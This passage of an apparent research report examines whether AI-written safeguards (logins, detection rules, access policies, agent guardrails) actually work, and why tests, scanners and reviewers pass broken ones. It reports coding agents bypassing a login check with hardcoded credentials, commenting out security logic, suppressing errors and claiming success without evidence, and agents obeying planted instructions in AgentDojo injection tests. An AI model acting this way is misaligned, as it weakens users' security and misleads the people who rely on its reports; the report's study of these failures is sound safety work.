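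Agents forget requirements because they have no complete and lasting memory of a project. In each session, an agent rebuilds its picture of the project from the user's messages, the files it opens and the recent conversation. That picture may leave out a requirement from two weeks ago, or the eleven old addresses that need the same check as the new ones. Experienced developers forget things too, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge, but in conventional projects a reviewer or a release checklist often catches the omission. Someone who builds an application alone and can't read the code has no reviewer or checklist to catch it.

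The most worrying cause is a repair that weakens a check. In one audited application, an agent ran into an error in the login service and got around it by adding a separate login route, with a fixed email address and password written into the code. A comment in the code read: "Hardcoded check since Supabase Auth is broken". The application appeared to work again, but the agent had treated the login check as the cause of the error and bypassed it.

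Agents also appear to do this outside vibe coding. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, reviewed 16,586 public problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 cases in which an agent had done harm during ordinary work. More than 65% of these happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. When agents couldn't complete a task, they often suppressed the errors or reported success without evidence. One agent responded to failing tests by commenting out the security logic, so the code stayed in the file but no longer ran.

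These complaints come from users who noticed a problem, so they can't show how often such failures happen, especially since users tend to miss the silent ones. On the study's five-point severity scale, the commented-out security logic is an example of a three, and a surprise cloud bill of $2,400 is an example of a five.

Sometimes the model isn't capable enough to write a working safeguard. In a test in *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), two models had to write a function that encrypts text with a given key. Both wrote repeated checks of the function's inputs and no encryption. At a glance, the result would pass for careful code, since careful programmers check their inputs. But the same two models also failed to write the working part of a function that was supposed to run a command, so the weakness seems to be general rather than specific to safeguards. Stronger models are less likely to make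 this mistake, but their greater ability doesn't help much when an agent has identified a problem and leaves it unfixed.

### Knowing about the risk and shipping the code anyway

Most of these explanations come from reading code afterwards, when a plausible story can easily be mistaken for a cause. Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they returned projects to the state just before a vulnerability appeared, asked a coding agent for the same feature again, and checked whether it repeated the mistake. They did this under different conditions, including other models and more careful prompts.

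In the earlier version, with ordinary settings and a prompt that a non-expert might write, the same or a similar vulnerability reappeared in 18 of 45 runs (40%), so the original flaws were not just chance. The 40% isn't an estimate for vulnerabilities in general, because the researchers picked these 15 vulnerabilities, from three projects, partly because they could reproduce them.

The researchers then read the agents' records of their own work. In the current version, 434 runs ended with insecure code, and in 90 of these (21%) the agent had named the risk and shipped the code anyway. In the earlier, smaller experiment, the share was 32%. Often the agent only left a warning or a recommendation in a comment.

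A more ordinary explanation than concealment is that the agents built the features users asked for and treated a warning comment as enough to deal with what was missing. The finding doesn't show that they were trying to hide the problem, since their comments named it. An experienced colleague might well leave the same kind of note and expect somebody to read it. In vibe coding, there may be nobody who reads it, so work put off until later, such as adding a password check, can be forgotten.

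The cause of the other 344 insecure runs is less clear. The agents didn't mention the risk in their records, but they might have recognised it if asked, as the assistant in *From Preventive to Reactive* did when the participant asked about further concerns. The 21% is best taken as the share of insecure runs that ignorance can't explain.

### Why general rates of insecure code don't answer the question

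Some published figures for AI-written code are much higher. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* found that models introduced a known vulnerability in roughly 44% of its test tasks. The average pass rate across more than 100 models is 56%, almost the same as the 55% in the company's first report. The best of the newest group, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68%. These figures measure how often models write code with known vulnerabilities, not how often the safeguards they write fail to work.

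Veracode covers four programming languages and four categories of vulnerability, and pass rates vary widely by category. Models passed 87% of the time on choosing cryptographic algorithms and 83% on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in somebody else's browser, and 12% on log injection, in which a visitor forges entries in a log file. The average therefore depends heavily on how many tasks of each kind the test includes. None of the four categories covers logins or permissions, the subject of most of the public cases.

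The tests also used raw models with no instructions about security, rather than agents that run and revise their work, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). Veracode sells tools for finding and fixing insecure code, so it has no reason to look for a more reassuring way to present its figures, though that doesn't make them wrong.

CWEval, a public set of 119 programming tasks, comes closer to testing whether safeguards work. A model writes one function per task, and the benchmark tests whether the function does its job and whether it withstands an attack. As with J, a function that refuses everything gets no credit.

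*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval and collected 380,800 programs. For the newest flagship model in each of seven families, between 13% and 28% of the programs worked but failed the attack test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. In every family, the newest flagship produced more code that both worked and was secure than the first version tested.

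That study didn't include Anthropic's models, but *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same tasks with a plain prompt. Sonnet produced working code 84.7% of the time and code that was both working and secure 81.2% of the time. About 4% of its working programs failed the attack test, compared with 29.2% for the four smaller open models in the study.

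A few CWEval tasks ask for a safeguard. In one, a function has to verify the signature on a token that identifies a user. The insecure programs in C, Go and JavaScript that Santos de Moura and colleagues inspected verified the signature with the right key, but accepted any variant of the signing method instead of requiring a specific one. Among the working programs, 73% in Go and 71% in C had a weakness of this kind, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name a method before it will read a token, so almost every Python program named one. The library's design explains such a wide gap far better than a model's security knowledge does.

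Even this check, though too loose, enforces something, because an attacker still needs the key to produce a signature that the function will accept. CWEval labels the program "insecure", the same label it gives a program with no check at all. The same goes for the tasks about web page headers, where the programs carefully checked what type of header they had received but then copied its contents without removing the line breaks that an attacker could use to add headers of their own.

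Benchmarks of this type also leave out most of the ways in which ineffective safeguards arise. Three of the four failure modes that tend to produce them need a project with some history or a purpose, and a single function has no older routes that an agent could forget to protect, no unfinished task, and no broken login service that somebody urgently wants working. The fourth, hallucination, could still occur in a single function, but if the invented call breaks the function outright, the ordinary test catches it.

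In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding agents build 400 complete web applications and ran the same set of scanners on all of them. After he removed likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained, about 17 per application. He didn't confirm that any of them was exploitable, and more than a fifth concerned outdated third-party packages.

Half of the applications came from prompts that included a paragraph of security requirements, such as password hashing and secure sessions. Given these prompts, the agents often added login and session code to applications whose specifications mentioned no users. Andročec counted the scanners' findings in this code but didn't test whether the logins blocked anyone.

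## How well do detection rules, access policies and filters written by AI work?

Some safeguards are files separate from the application they protect. For example, a company may keep thousands of rules for spotting attacks in its logs, and a policy file that lists who may approve a payment. Researchers can test these files more easily than a login built into an application, because they can load a file into the program that uses it and see what it catches or allows.

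Most of the files AI models write are valid in form, but many don't do their job. In one set of tests, detection rules written by the better AI methods caught roughly 70% to 80% of the attacks they were written for. In another, two leading models got about a third of access policies completely right. There is much less evidence about filters for AI agents.

### Detection rules

A detection rule is a standing search for signs of an attack. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes it as a pattern that software compares with every record in a stream of logs. Sigma rules search logs, Snort and Suricata rules search network traffic, and YARA rules search files. A Suricata rule might raise an alert whenever a computer looks up the web address that a particular virus uses to contact its operators.

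A valid rule can still match nothing. It may look for the right text in the wrong part of a message, or search a log field that the organization's systems don't record. It may also sit in a folder that the detection program never loads.

*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) reports the clearest test of AI-written rules. Yamamoto and Katsurai collected 281 known flaws in routers and other connected devices, each exploitable with a single web request. They used six methods to write Suricata rules for these attacks: their own, three earlier AI methods (RuleXploit, GRIDAI and Moreno), and two that don't use a language model (CMIRGen and AutoCombo). They then replayed the attacks, along with 281 harmless exchanges from real devices, and counted the alerts. The J column is this report's own calculation.

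| Method | Uses a language model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and Katsurai's own | Yes | 81.5% | 0.0% | 0.815 |
| GRIDAI | Yes | 69.5% | 0.5% | 0.690 |
| RuleXploit | Yes | 72.7% | 5.3% | 0.674 |
| CMIRGen | No | 54.9% | 10.3% | 0.446 |
| AutoCombo | No | 40.9% | 4.3% | 0.366 |
| Moreno | Yes | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.147 |

The Moreno rules raised no false alarms but missed 85% of the attacks. The three earlier AI methods produced a rule for most attacks, but many of those rules never fired because they contained the wrong text or searched the wrong part of the request.

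The test was also lenient, because each rule only had to catch the attack it was written from. The detection rate therefore measures whether a rule works at all, and a slightly different attack might get past it. But all the AI methods ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model, and larger models would probably write better rules. The false-alarm figures are rough. Zero alarms in 281 harmless exchanges is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, which would be far too high on a network handling millions of requests a day.

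*RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran a larger test in which a stronger open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote Suricata rules from recordings of network traffic from 1,296 pieces of malware. Before any checking or repair, an average of 81.8% of the rules per recording loaded, and 72.1% fired on the traffic they were written from. Depending on how the study counted recordings that got no rule, between 12% and 28% of the rules that loaded never fired. The study's other figures fit the lower estimate better.

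Running the rules and repairing the failures helped, but 95 of the recordings (7%) still ended up with valid rules that missed all the traffic that expert-written rules flagged.

Claude Opus 5, a frontier model working as a coding agent, wrote rules with a different weakness. On a sample of 200 recordings, they covered 97% of the traffic the expert rules flagged, but raised 11 times as many alerts as the expert rules. Rehman and colleagues treat the expert rules as the correct answer and count anything else as an error, so some of the extra alerts may have been useful. Still, few security teams could read 11 times as many alerts.

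A rule that produces too many alerts can become ineffective later, when staff add exceptions to reduce them. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, such exceptions accumulate in shared collections of rules and tend to stay. An attack that matches an exception no longer triggers the rule.

It's hard to tell from reading a rule how often it will raise false alarms. In *Trident* (2026), Google's Gemini model wrote a malware rule based on behaviour it considered suspicious in one program. The rule also flagged 158 of 7,006 harmless programs, or 2.3%. Gemini went on to write 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples, too many to review by hand.

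Rules can also be too narrow. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes 452 AI-written YARA rules, most of which look for one specific string or pattern. Ten of the 452 each caught more than 100 malicious packages, and one caught 568. In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025), the security company Sublime Security compared its AI agent's rules for malicious emails with those of its own experts. The agent's rule was narrower in the case the company examined closely. The company acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because the agent worked from a single email and the experts from a large collection.

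### Scores that aren't detection rates

In Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark, an AI agent reads a report about an attack, searches through logs and writes a detection rule. The logs come from attacks that Microsoft staged on real machines. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 50 tasks, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. Microsoft's page for the benchmark later added Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the top score to 0.685.

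The 64% and 69% are benchmark scores, not the share of attacks caught. About a third of the score is for intermediate steps, such as picking the right report. The rest is for the finished product, a database query and a Sigma rule that the agent writes. The benchmark runs the query on the logs, but it doesn't run the Sigma rule. Another AI model, GPT-5-Mini, judges the rule by reading it.

The average score fell from 0.585 on Linux machines to 0.282 on cloud systems. All eight cloud tasks were in the hardest category, so it isn't clear whether the models were bad at cloud systems or just at complicated attacks.

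Other studies check the rules without running them. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) checks whether AI-written Sigma rules are valid, whether they convert into searches for common log systems, and whether their "condition" lines are correct. The condition line combines a rule's search terms, for example by requiring one and excluding another. This line was correct in every rule from every model. But a rule with a correct condition line still matches nothing if it searches a field that the logs don't contain.

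*Sigma-Hunter* (2026) uses an AI judge to score rules. Its averages leave out any output the judge couldn't score, so a model lost no points for returning something unusable. Rehman and colleagues list several more studies that rely on an AI judge or on similarity to a reference rule, including *GenTI* (2026). They object that neither method shows whether a rule loads, fires on the attack or ignores harmless traffic.

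Asking human experts is better, though their answers are still opinions about text. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) asked specialists about AI-written network rules and reports "critical gaps" between rules that are valid and rules that are fit to deploy.

Testing a rule in a simulated environment may not show how well it will work in a real one. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes a program that builds Sigma rules from templates, not with an AI model. The first version of its rules caught none of the 50 attacks set aside for testing. An improved version caught 30 in a simulated log system but only 15 in a real one. The difference came from the software that translated the rules for the real system, which needed a workaround for one pattern symbol. The same thing could happen to an AI-written rule, and a judge reading the original rule couldn't detect it.

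### How many rules in live systems can't fire?

People also write rules that never fire. The best-known figures come from CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules and so benefits from alarming numbers. Its 2025 report covered more than 13,000 rules from hundreds of live log-monitoring systems. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025).

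CardinalOps's earlier reports give 25% in 2021 (covered in BetaNews' *Poor SIEM configuration puts enterprises at risk*), 12% in 2023 (from the release on PR Newswire) and 18% in 2024 (from CardinalOps itself). The samples changed from year to year, so the differences may not mean much. If one trusts the company's methods, between an eighth and a quarter is a reasonable summary.

The CardinalOps figure measures something different from the 12% to 28% of gpt-oss-120b's rules that loaded but never fired. CardinalOps attributes the broken rules it found mostly to misconfigured data sources and missing log fields, so many of them may have worked when written and stopped when a log source changed. Those gpt-oss-120b rules failed to fire even on the traffic they were generated from. An AI-written rule that does fire on that traffic can still stop working later for the same reasons as any other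 rule.

Testing rules on malware they weren't written for gives a fairer comparison. Rehman and colleagues ran each recording's rules, after checking and repair, on other malware from the same family. The AI-written rules fired in 58% of cases and the expert-written rules in 55%. The experts' rules were more accurate, but partly by definition, because they also served as the answer key.

### Access policies

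An access policy is a list of rules for who may do what. When someone tries to open a record or approve a payment, the application sends the request to a separate program, which checks it against the policy and returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA are widely used policy languages.

A policy can look right and still allow too much. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a company where only finance managers can pay invoices, and only during business hours. The invoice must already be approved, unless the manager is on the company network. A natural way to write this in Cedar is with one rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for managers on the company network. Both rules are valid. But Cedar allows a request if any "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so the second rule also lets managers on the network pay unapproved invoices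 outside business hours.

Zhou and colleagues tested for this sort of mistake with 375 written scenarios. For each one, a program checked three things about the model's policy:

- It allows nothing beyond a stated limit.
- It allows everything that the requirements say it must.
- It lets at least one legitimate request through, which a policy that denies everything would not.

The program uses logic to check whether any possible request would break the rule, instead of testing a sample of requests, so it can't miss a violation within the scenario.

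GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%. Both models passed around 70% of the individual checks, so most of the failed policies were probably partly right. A policy also fails if it's too strict, so not every failure is a security hole.

Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test rather than the models. An AI model wrote the requirements, an automated system built the checks from them, and people reviewed only a sample. Zhou and colleagues also reworded the finance example for publication to spell out which cases to allow and deny, which suggests that the original was less clear. A model that interpreted a vague requirement reasonably, but not in the way the checks expected, would have lost marks. But real requirements are often vague too, and a reasonable interpretation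 can still give the wrong person access.

Results on other tasks vary widely. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) had a model write policies directly for 200 cases with known correct answers, and 66% of its policies were exactly equivalent to those answers. In a second test, which used requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, the model also had to define the policy's terms, such as "patient" or "reviewer". Its policies decided only 109 of 253 requests correctly, or 43%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

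A small mistake in defining the terms can undo a rule. In another example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. If the policy records "band member" as a role that a user either has or doesn't have, members of any band can download it. They point out that no later check in their system would reveal this mistake, because each one uses the same terms.

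Models can also omit a condition that the requirements state in only a few words. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that looks for phrases such as "their own records" in the requirements and checks that the finished Rego policy has a matching condition. Without that condition, a rule meant to let patients read their own records lets them read everyone's. The Lovable site's row-level rules similarly exposed other people's data.

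In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 228 public software projects that use one of the three policy languages, hid the existing policies, and had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro write new ones from the code, comments and documentation. After automatic repair, at least 99% of the new policies were valid. Two other AI models wrote test requests with expected answers, about half "allow" and half "deny".

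If exactly half of the requests should be denied, J follows from the share of correct answers:

J = 2 × share correct − 1

A policy that allows everything gets half of the answers right and scores zero. The approximate J values below are again this reference's own.

| Language | Answers that matched the tests | Approximate J |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 98.2–99.6% | 0.96–0.99 |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% | 0.64–0.73 |
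| Rego | 76.3–80.2% | 0.53–0.60 |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the gap to complexity. Most of the OpenFGA decisions depended on no more than one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego decisions depended on six or more. This fits the other studies, where models did badly on rules with exceptions.

These figures could be too high, because the tests came from the same code and documents as the policies and could repeat the same misunderstandings, and because each set of tests left a good part of the policies untested. The figures could also be too low, because some of the tests were wrong. When two people reviewed a sample of 390 tests, they accepted between 91.5% and 96.9%, depending on the language.

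Between 40.6% and 55.7% of the existing policies in those projects failed the official validity check for their language, compared with 1% or less of the AI-written ones. Failing the check doesn't necessarily mean that a policy enforced nothing. In one monitoring project, for example, all four policy files became valid once the researchers added a small missing configuration file. The sample also included test projects and others with few followers.

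Human mistakes in access rules can be harmful at large companies too. In 2023, Microsoft researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data by attaching an overly broad access token to a download link, according to Mostofa and colleagues. Most evidence on AI-written policies concerns permissions inside applications. There is little evidence of similar quality on cloud permissions or firewall rules.

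### Filters and guardrail code for AI agents

AI agents can send emails, make payments and delete files, so developers put filters between an agent and its tools. AI models can write these filters. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a user states a rule in plain language, such as "the agent may not email anyone outside the company", and a model writes a short Python function to enforce it. Before each action, another AI step picks out the relevant details, such as the recipients, and the function allows or denies the action.

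Even if the function is correct, it can let a forbidden email through if the step before it overlooks a recipient. A filter may also be too coarse. *Sapien* (2026) uses, for comparison, a simple allow-list that a model writes from the task description. The list permits or forbids each tool for the whole task, so an agent that needs to send one email is allowed to send any email to anyone.

There is little evidence on how well AI-written filters of this kind work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), for instance, covers two applications and tests the finished guardrails on 100 inputs. Security engineers approved the policies after minor changes, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well the guardrails would stop someone trying to get past them.

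*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into gates that check each of an agent's actions. It tests them on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them. Without a gate, the attacks succeeded 44% to 47% of the time in the banking tasks and 59% to 71% in the workplace chat tasks, depending on the model behind the agent. With a gate, none of the attacks the benchmark counted led to a harmful action in either set of tasks.

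In the travel tasks, one attack, a planted calendar event, got through with both models because the gate's rule was weaker than the written policy. A second attack, which got through with only one model, had the agent email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named. The gate enforced its policy correctly in that case, since nobody had written a rule against this.

The zeros also leave out some harm. In the banking tasks, attackers still redirected payments to people the user had paid before, and in nine of one model's office tasks, the agent deleted things on an attacker's orders. AgentDojo counted none of these as successful attacks because it checks for particular outcomes. It also counted 10.5% of attacks on one model's chat tasks as successful when no harmful action had taken place.

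As with any filter, these results are incomplete without the share of ordinary tasks that the agent can still finish. *Sapien* measures both security and task completion. To measure security, it assumes that an attacker controls almost everything the agent does, and uses another AI model to search for any harmful sequence of actions that the policy would allow.

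## Why do tests, scanners and reviewers pass them?

Before an application goes live, its developers usually test it, scan the code for known flaws and ask somebody to review it. A safeguard that enforces nothing can pass all three checks, often because nobody tries the action it is supposed to block. Tests mostly confirm that the program gives the right results, scanners look for dangerous code, and reviewers judge what the code seems to do.

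### Tests that never try anything forbidden

A functional test gives a program an input and compares the result with the expected one. For a login page, the obvious test is to enter a correct password and check that the account opens. The empty password function passes this test because it accepts every password, including the correct one.

Of the two rates that make up J, a test set containing only legitimate requests measures the false-alarm rate but not the detection rate. A safeguard that lets everything through therefore passes every test. A working safeguard can at best match that score, and it scores lower if it blocks a legitimate request.

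Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, had 15 AI models write network programs and then attacked the results. One task was a gateway that reassembles large messages, which cross the internet in fragments, each labelled with the position of its bytes. An attacker can send fragments whose positions overlap. Computers resolve the overlap in different ways, so a security device may inspect one version of a message while the target receives another. The safe response is to discard the whole message.

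Kimi-2.6, an AI model, wrote three gateways and could run a small set of public tests as it worked. All three gateways passed every test. But 8 of 9 attacks succeeded against each of two gateways, and 6 of the 7 attacks that gave a clear result succeeded against the third. The gateways sorted the fragments by position and joined them without handling overlaps. This was enough to pass because none of the public tests contained an attack.

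The same model wrote three more gateways after receiving a full set of security rules. These programs checked for overlapping fragments and dropped any message that contained them. Two of the nine attacks succeeded against one gateway, and none succeeded against the other two. Only two of the nine attacks rely on overlapping fragments, though, so the earlier programs must have lacked other checks too.

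This case is extreme because Kimi-2.6 did worst of any model on this task, and the median model's gateways stopped every attack even without the full rules. The flawed gateways also lacked a check rather than containing an empty one. But the public tests couldn't distinguish the two sets of programs, and they couldn't have distinguished an empty overlap check from a working one either.

Tests can miss a rule even when the developer has written it down. Another task was to write a DNS resolver, a program that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Each answer comes with a time limit for storing it, and the security rules required the programs to cap that limit so that a bad answer couldn't stay in use for too long. The public tests checked that programs discarded answers on time, but never included an answer with an excessive limit. Seven of the 14 models that completed this task wrote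 programs that used whatever limit they received, without capping it.

Revising a program to pass tests may make it easier to attack. When another model, MiniMax-2.5, could test and repair its web-forwarding programs, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 25% to 42%. The difference is only a couple of attacks, so it could be chance.

### Tests written by the same AI

Coding agents usually write tests for their own code. If an agent misunderstands what a safeguard should do, its tests are likely to repeat the mistake. Suppose the agent assumes that any signed-in customer may open any invoice. Its test might sign in as one customer, open another customer's invoice, and pass when the invoice appears.

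*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often five models' tests caught faults in their own code. It used programs in which a model had made a mistake, excluding those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Tests that the model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from only the task description.

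Tests that models wrote from a description of the program caught more faults than tests they wrote after seeing the faulty code, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. The likely explanation is that a model that has seen the faulty code copies its behaviour into the test as the expected answer. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was above 95% for both kinds of test, so a team that relied on it wouldn't have noticed the difference. Asking the models to reason step by step had no real effect.

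Even 25% is low, but the five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were small or inexpensive, and the tasks were general programming exercises. Stronger models would presumably catch more.

Other studies also find that coverage is a poor guide to whether tests catch bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that when a model writes tests from buggy code, coverage correlates only weakly with finding the bug. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some test suites ran every line of a program but detected only 4% of the faults the researchers had deliberately introduced.

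A test can also leave out the safeguard altogether. To make tests fast and repeatable, programmers often replace a component with a mock, a stand-in with simulated behaviour. If the test for an order page swaps the login check for a mock that always returns "valid", it passes whether or not the real check works. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million code changes from 2025. When coding agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for other contributors. The researchers searched the code for words such as "mock" and "fake", so the study doesn't show how many of the mocks replaced a safeguard, and many were probably sensible.

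Some tests run the code without checking anything. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) found that 80.2% of 86,156 sets of changes that agents had made to test files contained only weak checks or none.

That figure probably overstates the problem. When an agent edits one line of an old test, the count excludes any good checks elsewhere in the file. In newly created test files, the share with a strong check ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Banik and colleagues also class a plain true-or-false check as weak, though that may be the right check for a safeguard. For example, a test that enters a wrong password and requires the answer "false" would count as weak.

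Agents may be no worse than people at writing tests that check results. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) in Java projects. The odds that a new test checked a result were 1.71 times as high if an agent had taken part. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) didn't find the clear gap in quality that the researchers had expected between agents' checks and people's, although agents used weak checks somewhat more often. Neither result applies to the invoice example, where the test contains a check but expects the wrong answer.

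Even tests for a particular security flaw may never run the code. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), many tests in an existing collection of known vulnerabilities only search the repaired file for a keyword or an error message. Adding a comment with the right words could pass such a test without fixing the flaw. Lovable's first scan had a similar weakness because it checked only whether a policy existed.

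### What static analysers look for

Static analysers search code for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a database query that includes text typed by a visitor. Some also trace how data moves through the program. An empty password function gives them little to find because it makes no dangerous call and builds no query. Detecting that something is missing would require information about what the function is for.

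*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji et al., 2026) compared analysers' verdicts with the results of running the code. It audited three methods for making AI write safer code. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, and SafeCoder trains a model further on examples of secure code. PromSec scans the model's code, repairs it and revises the instructions, repeating until the scanner finds nothing or a limit is reached.

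| Method | Model behind it | CodeQL found no flaw | Did not run properly | Worked and passed the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | CodeGen | 66.3% | 46.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | CodeLlama-7B | 64.8% | 37.0% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |

CodeQL, a widely used analyser, passed between 7 and 21 times as many programs as the tests did. PromSec had the best CodeQL score but also the most broken programs. Tessa and colleagues suggest that PromSec often got rid of warnings by removing or simplifying code.

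They describe 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs as non-functional, but these percentages are shares of all the programs they requested, not of those that CodeQL passed. The share among the passed programs must be at least as high as this reference's own calculation for SVEN suggests. CodeQL flagged 13.1% of the requested programs. Even if all of those were broken, the broken share of the programs it passed would be

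(46.0 − 13.1) / 66.3 = 0.50

or 50%. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

Analysers look for dangerous code and don't check whether code does its job. An ineffective safeguard often contains nothing dangerous, so it can pass a scan without enforcing anything. A clean scan is therefore not evidence that a team's safeguards work.

The exact figures deserve some caution. The three methods use models that are now several generations old, and current models write far fewer broken programs. The paper also reports a stricter score, which counts only programs that pass both the tests and every analyser. For all three methods, this score is higher than the share of programs that passed the tests, which should be impossible.

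*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Six common tools together missed 88 of 90 flaws that the researchers had proved mathematically, and CodeQL found none. But most of these flaws were numbers growing too large for the space set aside for them, so the result is weak evidence about how well the tools check logins or permissions. Blain and Noiseux run a company that makes a competing analyser.

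### What human reviewers go by

Human reviewers can check whether a function does what it is meant to do, but they may not look that closely. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) cites research showing that developers can trust AI-written code without good reason and generally have trouble spotting security problems. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes earlier work on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code.

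These findings concern vulnerabilities in general. There seems to be no published detection rate for people reviewing safeguards that look finished but do nothing. In one discouraging case, Cloudflare's OAuth library lacked a basic check despite expert review.

Reviewers also let weak tests through. In the data that Banik and colleagues studied, project maintainers accepted 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests had only weak checks or none, and 59.7% of those with the strongest checks. But the pull requests with strong checks were much larger, and after adjusting for size and several other differences, they were somewhat more likely to be accepted. Reviewers may take some notice of test quality, but poor tests rarely stop a change.

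Names and comments can make ineffective safeguards harder to spot. The "securelyStoreTokens" function that Deng and colleagues found would reassure anyone who read only its name. AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *CIPHER* (2026) instructs an AI reviewer not to treat comments as evidence of security or be influenced by names such as "secure_key". The researchers evidently expected this to be a problem, though the instruction doesn't show how often such names would mislead a model.

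### Can models judge their own code?

A model that could identify the insecure parts of its code could at least send them to a person. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested this ability in three models. Each model wrote programs for 100 security tasks, then estimated the probability that each program was secure. When a well-calibrated model gives programs an 80% chance of being secure, 80% of them are secure.

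The models were overconfident. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 38.3% of all the programs were insecure even though the model had given them at least an 80% chance of being secure. On another set of tasks, repairing known vulnerabilities in real projects, the range was 70% to 83%.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Siddiq and colleagues told the models to assume that the program worked, but then counted every program that failed an ordinary test as insecure, so a model could lose marks for a program with a bug but no security flaw. The paper also gives lower figures for the small tasks, 9% to 17%, where it compares them with the repairs. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next) are older or smaller than those people now use for serious work.

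Models do better when asked to review flawed code for security. Blain and Noiseux showed models 89 flawed programs that the models had written, and the models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%. The test also can't provide a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate J.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, asked newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, whether finished code was correct. The models were right 53% of the time on average, which gives a J of only about 0.06 if half of the code was correct. The code came from ordinary programming requests, so a specific question about a login check might get a better answer. Still, this is a poor result, because many agents review their own work this way. Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents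 reported a request as done once their own tests passed, even when those tests had missed a mistake.

A model can name a check that a program needs and still leave it out when writing the program, so a good answer about which checks are needed doesn't show that the program has them. Li and colleagues tested this with five checks. In 22 of the 26 cases where the model's program lacked the check, the model had named it in most of its answers.

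One of these checks protects a DNS resolver against forged replies. The resolver writes the website's name in a random mix of capital and small letters, and accepts a reply only if it repeats the same mix, which a forger would have to guess. This defence appeared in the answers of 13 of 14 models when they were asked, but in none of the 42 programs. The programs did compare the name in the reply with the name they had asked for, but they converted the reply to small letters first, which erased the mix. A hurried reviewer could easily mistake that comparison for the defence.

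The written security rules hadn't mentioned this defence. When Li and colleagues added a paragraph about it and had the models write the programs again, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 34%. Most of the models were able to write the check, but didn't until the rules called for it.

It was more informative to have the model play the resolver in a conversation while the researchers sent it attacks. This test flagged 14 of the 17 cases in which the model's program was vulnerable and 4 of the 98 in which the program was safe, a J of 0.78. The conversation could still be misleading. Six of the seven models whose programs stored excessive time limits applied the cap correctly when they played the resolver.

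### Should AI take over code review?

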